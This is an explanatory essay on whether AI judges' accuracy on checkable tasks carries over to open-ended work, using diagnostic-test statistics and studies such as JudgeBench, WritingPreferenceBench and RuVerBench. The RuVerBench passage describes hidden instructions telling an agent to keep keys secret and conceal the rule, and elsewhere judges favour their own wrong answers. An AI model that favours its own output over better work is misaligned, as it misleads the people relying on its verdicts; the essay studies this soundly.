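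In their simulations, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when many people were near the threshold. These rose to 98% and 99% when the ill and the healthy formed two more distinct groups. A fifth of the population was ill in both cases.

They also describe a hypothetical doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. Another study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected by the first study's figures, but only a 50% chance by the second's.

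Tests of AI judges can understate or overstate how well a judge does on ordinary work. JudgeBench may understate it because its errors are hard to spot. The "focus" items in RewardBench 2 may overstate it because the rejected answer responds to a different request, which should make it easier to identify.

Many researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. A JudgeBench score is likewise valid for the kind of question JudgeBench contains.

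Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between how common a disease was and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Some researchers have gone further and called test accuracy "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. Usher-Smith and colleagues offer the more practical advice of evaluating a test in the population where doctors will use it. Changes in sensitivity and specificity also matter for methods that correct a judge's scores for its error rates, because the correction that Lee and colleagues propose allows the share of correct outputs to change but assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

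### When experts check only some of the verdicts

Even a tester who has the right cases may know the truth about only some of them. In medicine, a definitive examination may be expensive or dangerous, so doctors often reserve it for patients whose first test was positive. This distorts the estimated accuracy of the first test, a problem called verification bias. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) explains a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983.

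The same problem arises if a developer has experts check mainly the outputs that a judge has passed. Suppose a judge passes 600 outputs and fails 400, and the experts check half of the passes but only a tenth of the fails:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 600 | 400 |
| Checked by experts | 300 | 40 |
| Good, among those checked | 240 (80%) | 8 (20%) |
| Estimated good, among all outputs | 480 | 80 |

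Among the checked outputs, 248 are good and the judge passed 240 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 96.8%. This is too high because the experts saw so few of the fails, where the good outputs that the judge missed would be. The correction applies the rates among the checked outputs to all the outputs with the same verdict:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{0.8\times 600}{0.8\times 600+0.2\times 400}=\frac{480}{560}=85.7\%$$

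By contrast, the correction raises specificity from 34.8% (the judge failed 32 of the 92 bad outputs that the experts saw) to 72.7% (320 of 440). Overall accuracy is 80% before and after the correction because the judge's passes and fails are equally reliable in this example, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

Corrections of this size also occur with real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the Begg and Greenes method lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%. Alonzo describes a much larger change in a study of 487 patients with chest pain who had a heart scan. Doctors gave the definitive examination to 62.5% of those with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan's estimated sensitivity was 74.1% among the patients they examined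 and 24.0% after correction.

Such corrections can depend on a few cases. In the invented example, the estimate of how many good outputs the judge failed is based on only eight that the experts found. If they had found four, the corrected sensitivity would be 92%, and if they had found twelve, it would be 80%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns about corrections when there are few false negatives.

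The correction also assumes that whether experts check an output depends only on the judge's verdict. Among the outputs the judge passed, those the experts checked must be similar to those they didn't, and the same must be true of the outputs it failed. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data can't confirm this kind of assumption, because the information needed to test it is missing.

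For AI judges, the assumption fails if nobody checks a whole type of task. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 outputs are programs and 600 are letters of advice, and all 340 checks were on programs. The formula still gives 85.7%, but it applies the rates for programs to the letters, and the developer can't tell this from the result. If experts had checked some letters with each verdict, the developer could correct programs and letters separately and add up the results. Without those checks, the developer has to assume the rates for letters.

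An alternative is to calculate every result that the unchecked outputs could produce, as in the calculation that gave 19% to 99% at the start of this section. Alonzo describes a medical version, which its inventors call the "test ignorance region". In the example with 340 checks, sensitivity could be from 39.5% to 98.5% if we assume nothing about the other 660 outputs. The uncorrected sensitivity of 96.8% is within that range, but it can't occur together with the uncorrected specificity of 34.8%. Sensitivity can be that high only if nearly all the unchecked outputs that the judge failed are bad, and specificity would then be at least 52%.

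### What "better" means

So far, the calculations have assumed that a correct verdict means the same thing everywhere. Medical researchers have found this assumption unsafe too. When they can't perform the preferred test on every patient, they sometimes use a different one for the rest. In De Groot and colleagues' example of appendicitis, a laboratory examination of the appendix can detect a few inflamed cells, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. The two methods define the disease differently, and the second may be closer to what a doctor needs to know.

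Treating two such standards as interchangeable can change a practical conclusion. De Groot and colleagues re-examined a study of a physical test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray, and those with a negative result a phone call about a week later, but 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When the researchers used those X-rays to correct the figures, they found that a negative result was less reassuring than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability the test needed. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each standard.

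The same advice applies to AI judges, because an answer key's standard for a good answer can differ from an expert reader's. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot whether to stop paying rent until the landlord fixes the heating. One reply describes the law accurately in every detail. Another has a small error in a date but warns that withholding rent could lead to eviction and suggests a safer course. The first reply is more accurate, but a housing lawyer may well prefer the second.

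Suppose a judge picks the more factually accurate reply in 95% of pairs, and the lawyer prefers that reply in 80% of the same pairs. The judge will agree with the lawyer in between 75% and 85% of pairs, depending on which pairs it gets wrong. A judge that always picked the more accurate reply would agree with the lawyer in 80%. So beyond a certain point, getting better at spotting factual errors does little to bring the judge's choices closer to the lawyer's.

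*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of problem using measurement theory, the social-science study of how to measure abstract qualities. Such a quality, for example helpfulness or the soundness of legal advice, is called a construct. A researcher starts with a broad idea of the construct, defines it precisely, devises a scoring procedure and uses it to produce scores. Construct validity is the extent to which those scores reflect the construct.

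One component is content validity, which means that the scoring procedure covers every relevant aspect of the construct. A multiple-choice law question has good content validity as a measure of legal knowledge, but not of legal advice, because it doesn't test whether the adviser understood the client's situation and explained the risks. A judge's accuracy on such questions has the same limitation, even if the test is large and carefully labelled.

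Another component is convergent validity, the degree to which scores agree with an accepted measure of the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues find that early studies of AI judges relied mainly on this kind of evidence, comparing the judges' scores with human ratings. They argue that this evidence is weak because researchers often gave the human raters vague or inconsistent instructions.

Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. Its annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that used AI judges on the same collection. One had its own definition of fluency, one had none, and one used the original but added the word "disfluency", which properly refers to a problem with speech. One scale ran from 1 to 3 and another from 1 to 100. A high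 correlation between these scores and the human ratings would therefore not prove that the people and the judges had rated the same quality. But this is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how much the different instructions changed the results.

Even with clearer instructions, qualified people could reasonably give different ratings to some items. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy.

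### When accuracy would transfer

A judge's score on checkable tasks holds for open-ended work only if "better" means the same thing, or nearly the same thing, in both. The judge must also be equally accurate on both, or the developer must know how much its accuracy differs. If accuracy varies with some feature of the outputs, such as their length or the subtlety of their faults, the test must include enough outputs of each kind for the developer to reweight the results to match open-ended work.

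A developer who only wants to choose between judges needs only their ranking to carry over. If judge A scores 95% on mathematics and 75% on essays, and judge B scores 85% and 65%, a developer who chooses by mathematics score will get the better judge of essays, even though the mathematics scores overstate both judges' accuracy on essays by 20 points. To decide how many of the judge's essay verdicts a person should check, the developer also needs to know how accurate it is on essays.

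Rankings would carry over in this way if most of a judge's verdicts depended on one general ability. This is plausible, because reading the instructions closely, following a long argument and noticing contradictions are useful in grading both proofs and policy papers. Chehbouni and colleagues quote a related argument from machine translation research that a model that can translate may also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. They add that some people consider comparing answers easier than producing them, but maintain that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

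The argument from translation gives only limited support to the idea that accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. It links judging a task to doing that same task, so a model's skill at mathematics would be evidence of how well it judges essays only if models that are good at mathematics also tend to write well. Experiments are needed to establish whether judging a task depends on being able to do it.

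A better reason to expect transfer is that open-ended work is full of checkable claims. Research reports contain figures and citations, and legal memos quote statutes. If only one of two answers contains a serious factual error, that error may decide the comparison. In the earlier example, 20% of the judge's tasks were checkable and 80% were open-ended. If half of its open-ended verdicts depend on such errors, and it judges those with the same 95% accuracy, only 40% of all its verdicts are of unknown accuracy. If it does at least as well as chance on those, its overall accuracy is between 77% and 97%, instead of between 59% and 99%.

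The assumption that the 95% still applies is weak. In a test pair, the judge can rely on one answer being right and the other wrong, but in a long report it has to pick out a doubtful claim among many sound ones, with no sign that there is an error, and then decide how much it matters. In *Beyond Consensus*, the judges accepted more than three quarters of the invalid feedback, even though it concerned programs that a person could run and inspect.

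## Experiments on what a judge's accuracy depends on

A judge that can solve a problem can check an answer against its own solution, but one that can't has to rely on other signs, such as whether the argument looks plausible. If judges work this way, their accuracy on a new kind of task will depend on whether they can do the task themselves. Researchers have tested this idea on questions with known answers.

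### Judging questions that the judge can't answer

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, which took about an hour per question. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, so the expense is $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and 15 of those answers were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

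Six models each answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because people had already marked these models' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

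The table gives Cohen's kappa between judges and people when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
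| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was less accurate on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. An expert's reference answer removed most of this difference in accuracy.

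The first of these results doesn't prove that failing to solve a question causes poor judging. Questions that a judge can't solve are probably harder in other ways, and some of the pairs include the judge's own wrong answer, which it may favour. The effect of the references is better evidence, because the questions and responses stay the same and only the reference changes.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.69 with human-written ones. The last two figures have overlapping margins of error. When people edited the references to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, well below the 0.50 with a reference answer to an unrelated question. Judges evidently rely on a relevant reference even when it is wrong.

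White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar results in a small experiment for *LiveBench*, the collection that supplied JudgeBench's logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Models that struggled with a hard problem also struggled to mark an answer to it, both in competition mathematics and in puzzles where the solver deduces from clues who has which hobby or nationality. The researchers called the results "not definitive".

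Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had each of 11 models compare its own answers with those of seven other models, and measured its accuracy on the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual knowledge and 0.90 for code.

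Part of this correlation follows from the design, since one of the two answers was always the judge's own. Suppose a judge solves 80% of the problems, the other model solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Only the judge is right on 40% of the problems, and only the other model on 10%. If the judge always picked its own answer, it would be right in four out of five pairs with exactly one correct answer. If it solved only half the problems, it would be right in half of those pairs. So the correlations probably overstate how much skill at a task helps a model compare two other models' answers.

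The strong models did tend to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When Chen, Wei and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning, the share of such errors fell substantially, and it fell more in mathematics and code than in factual knowledge.

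### What "solving" means without a single solution

In these experiments, a marker could tell whether a model had solved the problem. White and colleagues give a travel guide to Hawaii as an example of a task whose right answer is hard to define. "Solving" it could mean getting the facts right, such as which roads are open, or writing a guide that visitors find useful. A model might also be able to identify what makes a guide useful without being able to write one.

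The experiments are most directly relevant to a judge's knowledge of the facts. A judge that doesn't know a road has closed is unlikely to penalise a guide that sends people along it. Chen, Wei and colleagues make the same point about the factual claims and logic in persuasive essays. They also expect judges to favour their own work on subjective tasks, because this bias probably comes from how developers train the models. The researchers didn't test either idea.

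They advise measuring how well a model does a task before using it to judge that task. This is easy for mathematics, but for essays someone first has to rate the model's own essays. A developer who can get trustworthy ratings could use them to test the judge directly.

References are also harder to use on open-ended work, because an expert's essay is only one of many good essays. With the edited references, judges often marked correct answers wrong because the answers differed from the reference. A good essay can differ from even an excellent reference in its thesis, evidence and structure, so a judge might wrongly mark it down too. Krumdick and colleagues didn't examine this, since they deliberately chose questions with unambiguous answers.

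Skill at checkable tasks could still be useful evidence if the same models tend to be good at everything. Across the 40 models that White and colleagues tested, scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning were correlated with one another, but instruction following correlated only weakly with the other categories. Instruction following was the category closest to ordinary writing. Its tasks included summarising a news article or turning it into a story, but programs scored only whether the model obeyed instructions such as a word limit.

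On the other hand, models' overall LiveBench scores had a correlation of 0.91 with their ratings from visitors to Chatbot Arena, so models that do well on checkable tasks also tend to please visitors. But visitors ask about mathematics and code too, and both the scores and the ratings measure how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers.

### Pairs without plain errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of how judges compare texts when neither contains an obvious error. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from fairy tales and poems to cover letters and product manuals, and 20 models each wrote five responses to every task. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

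Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant a text was original and good enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were close enough in length. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

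Four standard reward models, which the paper calls sequence classifiers, agreed with the annotators on an average of 52.7% of pairs. Fourteen general models prompted to act as judges averaged 53.9%. Both averages are close to chance. The table lists all seven reward models and four of the prompted judges.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |
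| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard reward model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons before scoring | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons before scoring | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons before scoring | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
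| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | Prompted judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3, high effort | Prompted judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that reward models that reason before scoring reach 81.8%, but that is one model's score in one language. The three such models average about 65% over both languages, and the two besides the top scorer average 58%. In English, RM-Mistral-7B did slightly better than either of those two without writing any reasoning. Several of the prompted judges also reason at length, and one of them, o3, scored below chance. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that explicit reasoning is what makes a reward model good at judging writing.

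Later results don't support it either. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a standard reward model scored 67.7% on writing, while a generative one scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. The writing samples were the longest in the test, and the paper suggests that differences in formatting and phrasing may have interfered with the generative models' judgments.

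The table in *Beyond Correctness* also contains a probable copying error. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in all eight genres, which is very unlikely for two different models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has since reprinted the figures as Skywork-Gemma's. The mistake hardly affects the average. If one of the models had really scored 60%, the average for standard reward models would rise from 52.7% to 54.4%.

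Ying and colleagues describe both averages as indistinguishable from chance, but Doubao's 68.7% is well above it. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would usually score within three points of 50%. The averages also depend on which models the researchers chose. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so it is a poor guide to how well reward models trained on general preferences can judge writing. Its Chinese score, which the copying error doesn't affect, is still a small example of accuracy failing to transfer from mathematics to writing.

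The differences between genres are less certain than they look. Ying and colleagues stress that AceMath scored only 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all the models' scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so AceMath probably got two of 11 pairs right. English scriptwriting seems to have 23 pairs, on which 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% and three scored only 17.4%. Judges that were guessing would not score below 50% so consistently. They seem to share a preference that the annotators didn't have, though 23 pairs are too few to say much about scripts in general.

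The pairs are not matched as closely as the paper suggests. In English, the standard deviation of length is about 1,800 for the preferred texts and 600 for the rejected ones. These figures would be much closer if the two texts in each pair were nearly the same length. In Chinese, the median rejected text scored 1, a score the guidelines allow for awkward wording or even for writing in the wrong language. Some pairs may therefore contain obvious faults, which should have made them easier to judge.

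The labels may also be less reliable than they seem. If three people each choose one of two texts, at least two of them always agree, so requiring two to agree excludes a pair only when some annotators call a tie. The required gap in scores removes more of the doubtful pairs. But where one of the three annotators disagreed, it is unclear how often even a good judge should side with the majority.

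The results weaken the idea that a model has to be good at a task to judge it. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model adapted for judging, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the texts. The small model is probably not the better writer. A stronger test would have experts rate each judge's own writing and compare those ratings with the judge's accuracy, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did for mathematics and code.

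The paper also contrasts the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on objective tasks in RewardBench, and attributes the difference to the removal of errors. But the 52.7% is the average for four particular models, and the two tests differ in many ways besides errors. Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature more reliably by changing only that feature of the text.

### Edits that should change a verdict

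Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, took this approach with scientific sentences. Their judges had to decide whether a sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. The researchers made some edits that changed how much the sentence claimed and others that changed only its form, then calculated two rates:

$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)]\quad\text{for edits that keep the meaning}$$

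$$R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)]\quad\text{for edits that change the meaning}$$

$J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on the original sentence, and $J(Tx)$ is its verdict on the edited one. $S$ is the judge's invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged. $R$ is its responsiveness, the share of meaningful edits that change its verdict. A judge that passed every sentence would have perfect invariance and no responsiveness, so the two rates have to be read together.

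One of the paper's examples is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Suppose a judge grades how well this claim fits the evidence on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 or more is a pass, and gives the original a 4. If the judge still gives it a 4 when the sentence is in bold, this counts towards invariance. If changing "this basin" to "all basins" lowers the grade to 2, the verdict changes, which counts towards responsiveness. But if changing "may improve" to "improves" lowers the grade only to 3, the sentence still passes, so the edit counts as a miss even though the grade fell.

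Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that strengthened the sentence's claim and 96 that did not change its meaning. They then tested seven judges, converting each judge's grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or higher. The judges averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on responsiveness.

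The high invariance results partly from how the researchers chose the cut-offs. At this level of invariance, the judges changed their verdicts on only 32% of the meaningful edits, missing about two thirds of them. They still responded to meaning somewhat, since they changed their verdicts on just 5.5% of the harmless edits. Responsiveness ranged widely, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were smaller or cheaper models, so the leading judges may do better.

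Judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more cases (0.383) than when it had been made more certain (0.262), and this was true of all seven. They changed their verdict least often, 21% of the time, when the edit removed a word such as "may". Missing such an edit would matter in professional work. For example, a tenant may act very differently after reading that a clause "is unenforceable" than after reading that it "may be unenforceable".

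The study covers four domains but only one quality, whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Its measure of invariance leaves out edits that lengthen a sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these changed the meaning. According to the abstract, the two kinds of overclaiming respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but the authors write in the body of the paper that they haven't measured this.

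The researchers also tested whether the labels in existing tests depend on meaning by training simple classifiers to predict the better answer in each pair from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The classifiers were right on 62.4% of pairs in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, always picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. A judge could gain several percentage points from these cues and lose that advantage on other tasks, though the results don't prove that judges use them.

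### How much plain errors would help

By design, WritingPreferenceBench removes plain errors and the minimal edits make only small changes. In ordinary use, one essay may ignore the question or get basic facts wrong while the other doesn't. A judge that detects such failures will pick the better essay even if it can't assess style. Low scores on matched pairs could therefore understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use.

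Judges seem to do better when the responses they compare differ in quality. Krumdick and colleagues found higher agreement when judges compared a right and a wrong response from different models than when they graded a single response. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its kappa without a reference answer was 0.78 for pairs and 0.46 for single responses. The researchers attribute this partly to the large differences in quality within the pairs.

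*UniCreative* (2026) reports agreement of 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 78% for the best standard reward models and 80.7% for its own creative-writing judge. These scores are much higher than most on WritingPreferenceBench, but the models are different, so the gap doesn't show how much the matching matters.

The filter in WritingPreferenceBench removed 15% of the responses, which gives a rough idea of how often plain errors could decide a comparison. If faults occur independently, exactly one response would have a fault in about 26% of randomly chosen pairs (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). If a judge were right on 95% of those pairs and on 54% of the rest, the average accuracy of prompted judges, its overall accuracy would be about 64%. With Doubao-1.5-Pro's 68.7% in place of the 54%, it would be about 75%.

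Checking for plain errors would therefore help considerably, but most comparisons would still depend on other qualities. The share of comparisons that plain errors decide could be very different for legal memos or research reports, where subtle factual errors matter more and an automated filter would miss many of them. That share would fall if models made fewer plain errors, or if a developer compared several drafts from one reliable model.

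Matched pairs are also easier than ordinary ones in one respect, because Ying and colleagues kept only pairs whose texts differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Everyday comparisons include many texts of nearly equal quality, and judges will probably disagree with people more often on these. Choosing the slightly worse of two good letters does less harm than choosing one with a serious mistake, but a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

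## Expert checks of judges on work no program can check

Qualified people can mark work that no program can, so researchers can use their marks to test AI judges directly on that work. They have run such tests on mathematical proofs, scientific formulas, research reports, medical replies and legal writing. Some judges did about as well as the people they were compared with, but one gave high marks to three failed exam papers. The results depend heavily on the kind of work and on how much help the judge had.

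### Mathematical proofs

Suppose a problem asks for the largest whole number with a certain property, and the answer is 7. A model might find 7 by trying small numbers, and a program would mark it correct. If the problem also asks for a proof, the model has to show that no larger number works, and someone has to read the proof to check it. Programs can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs are in ordinary prose.

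Proofs are the cleanest test of whether a judge's accuracy carries over from checkable tasks, because a proof is right or wrong in the same sense as a final answer and lacks only an automatic check. With essays or legal advice, a judge may disagree with an expert because they have different ideas of what is good. If a judge marks final answers well but proofs badly, the reason must be that proofs are harder for it to mark.

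*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of proofs by language models that people marked correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, and a majority vote over five attempts raised this to 90.8%. The human baseline is 90.4%, based on all the proofs in the corpus that two people graded. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. If GPT-5 accepted about as many proofs as the human graders did, its kappa would be about 0.77.

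GPT-5 was therefore roughly as accurate as a human grader. With 292 proofs, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, much larger than the 1.1-point gap between GPT-5 and the baseline. The baseline also comes from a different set of proofs, which may have been easier or harder to grade.

It is harder to measure how much accuracy judges lose when they move from final answers to proofs, because the same judge must be tested on comparable items of both kinds. The nearest figure is Subramanian's 93.1% for GPT-5.6, a later model, on JudgeBench. But only about a sixth of JudgeBench is mathematics, and choosing between a right and a wrong answer is usually easier than deciding whether a single proof is valid. These figures are consistent with a small loss of accuracy and show no sign of a severe one.

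All but one of the judges compared were worse at marking their own proofs than other models' proofs. A model that overlooks a gap while writing a proof will probably overlook it again while marking. This fits the earlier finding that judges do badly on questions they can't answer themselves.

Proofs still differ greatly from most open-ended work. An expert can check a proof using only the text and established mathematics, whereas checking a legal memo or a medical reply also requires knowing facts about the world and what the reader needs.

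### Scientific laws

A program can measure how well a formula predicts new data, but a formula that predicts well can still make no scientific sense. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on finding formulas for 118 problems from published research. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

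The researchers therefore had an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, check each formula against a list of scientific requirements. They then compared pairs of formulas for the same problem. The formula that predicted the data better also got the higher validity score in only 53.6% of pairs, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no relationship. This result depends on how accurate the judge's scores are, but it suggests that predictive accuracy, which a program can check, is a poor guide to scientific validity, which a program can't check.

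To test the judges, five researchers with scientific training independently labelled 135 items for each of three questions, without seeing the judges' verdicts. For validity, the first judge's kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.82, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. For whether a model had recovered the structure of a hidden formula, the same judge's kappa was 0.84, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 between experts. A second judge, GPT-4.1, decided whether models had reproduced a published formula from memory. Its kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 between experts.

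This is one of the most favourable results for judges on expert-labelled work, though comparing them with the experts' majority slightly overstates how well they did. A majority of five experts is more reliable than any one of them, so it is easier for a good judge to agree with. If each expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, two experts will agree 82% of the time, but a judge that is also right 90% of the time will agree with the majority 89% of the time. When compared more fairly, with individual experts, the judges had kappas from 0.66 to 0.88, still close to the experts' agreement with one another.

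The judges also had a lot of help, which gave these expert questions most of the conditions of a checkable task. When assessing validity, GPT-5.4-mini could run code to see how a formula behaved, for example whether it ever gave a negative mass. For the other two questions, the judges were given the correct formula, and Krumdick and colleagues had already shown how much a correct reference answer helps.

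### Research reports and coding agents

A careful reader can check whether a research report cites a particular study or gives a figure for a particular year, even though the report has no answer key. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* presents RuVerBench, a benchmark in which a judge decides in each case whether an output meets one criterion. The benchmark has 1,615 cases on research reports and 843 on the logs of coding agents, models that work on software over many steps. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the logs about 49,400.

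In an example adapted from a real case, hidden instructions tell an agent never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule. The judge must decide whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It passes the reply because the key stayed secret, but the correct verdict is a fail because the agent disclosed the rule.

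A hired team and a separate internal group each labelled every case. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases (kappa 0.81), and the builders settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case. The annotators had shown on a trial set that they could apply the criteria accurately, but they were not necessarily experts in the subjects of the reports.

RuVerBench scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that marked everything as met would score 50%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and the human annotators scored 94.5%. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the human annotators scored 90.5%.

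The human figures have an advantage because the final labels came from the annotators' own verdicts. When the two groups agreed, both counted as right, and when they disagreed, one still did. With 90.4% agreement, their raw accuracy would average about 95% even if many of the labels they agreed on were wrong. The judge did well to match the human figures, since its verdicts played no part in the labels.

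Some judges were much less accurate on coding logs than on research reports. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, scored 89.3% on research reports but only 70.8% on coding logs. GPT-5.4, the best judge of coding logs, came fifth on research reports, where its accuracy was 95.1% for criteria about format and 86.4% for criteria about logic. A developer who tested a judge only on research reports, or only on format, could therefore considerably overestimate its overall accuracy.

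RuVerBench deliberately excludes the most open-ended questions by removing the roughly 6% of criteria that depended on personal preference or that nobody could settle from the available evidence. The remaining criteria cover a large part of what makes a report good, but someone still has to decide which ones matter and how much. A report could meet all of them and still miss the point of the question. High accuracy on single criteria shows that a judge can apply a standard set by a person, but it doesn't show that the judge could have set that standard itself.

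### Medical replies and learners' essays

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, also breaks quality into separate criteria, and physicians judged whether a sample of replies met them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used some of these verdicts to test three of the cheaper current language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give probabilities instead of text. In all, they used 5,003 human verdicts from seven public collections, divided into nine panels.

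On medical replies, the three language models agreed with the majority of the raters on 70.4%, 76.4% and 79.6% of criteria. On students' chemistry answers, which teaching assistants had marked against a checklist, the same judges were right on 76.1% to 79.2% of criteria. The judges were only slightly less accurate on medical advice than on a school subject, averaging 75.5% for medicine and 77.7% for chemistry. But Luna was 7 points worse on medicine, and Gemini was 3.5 points better.

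The same judges did far worse when rating English learners' essays on ordered levels. A single human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time. The three language models matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, mostly because they marked too low. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention, such as excusing mistakes normal for a learner. Rounding also contributed to the gap, because nearly half the labels fell exactly between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up.

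When asked for a score, the Decider matched the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as a human rater did, so the low scores don't mean that the essays lacked the information needed to rate them. The three language models could evidently read the essays, but they applied the levels differently from the raters.

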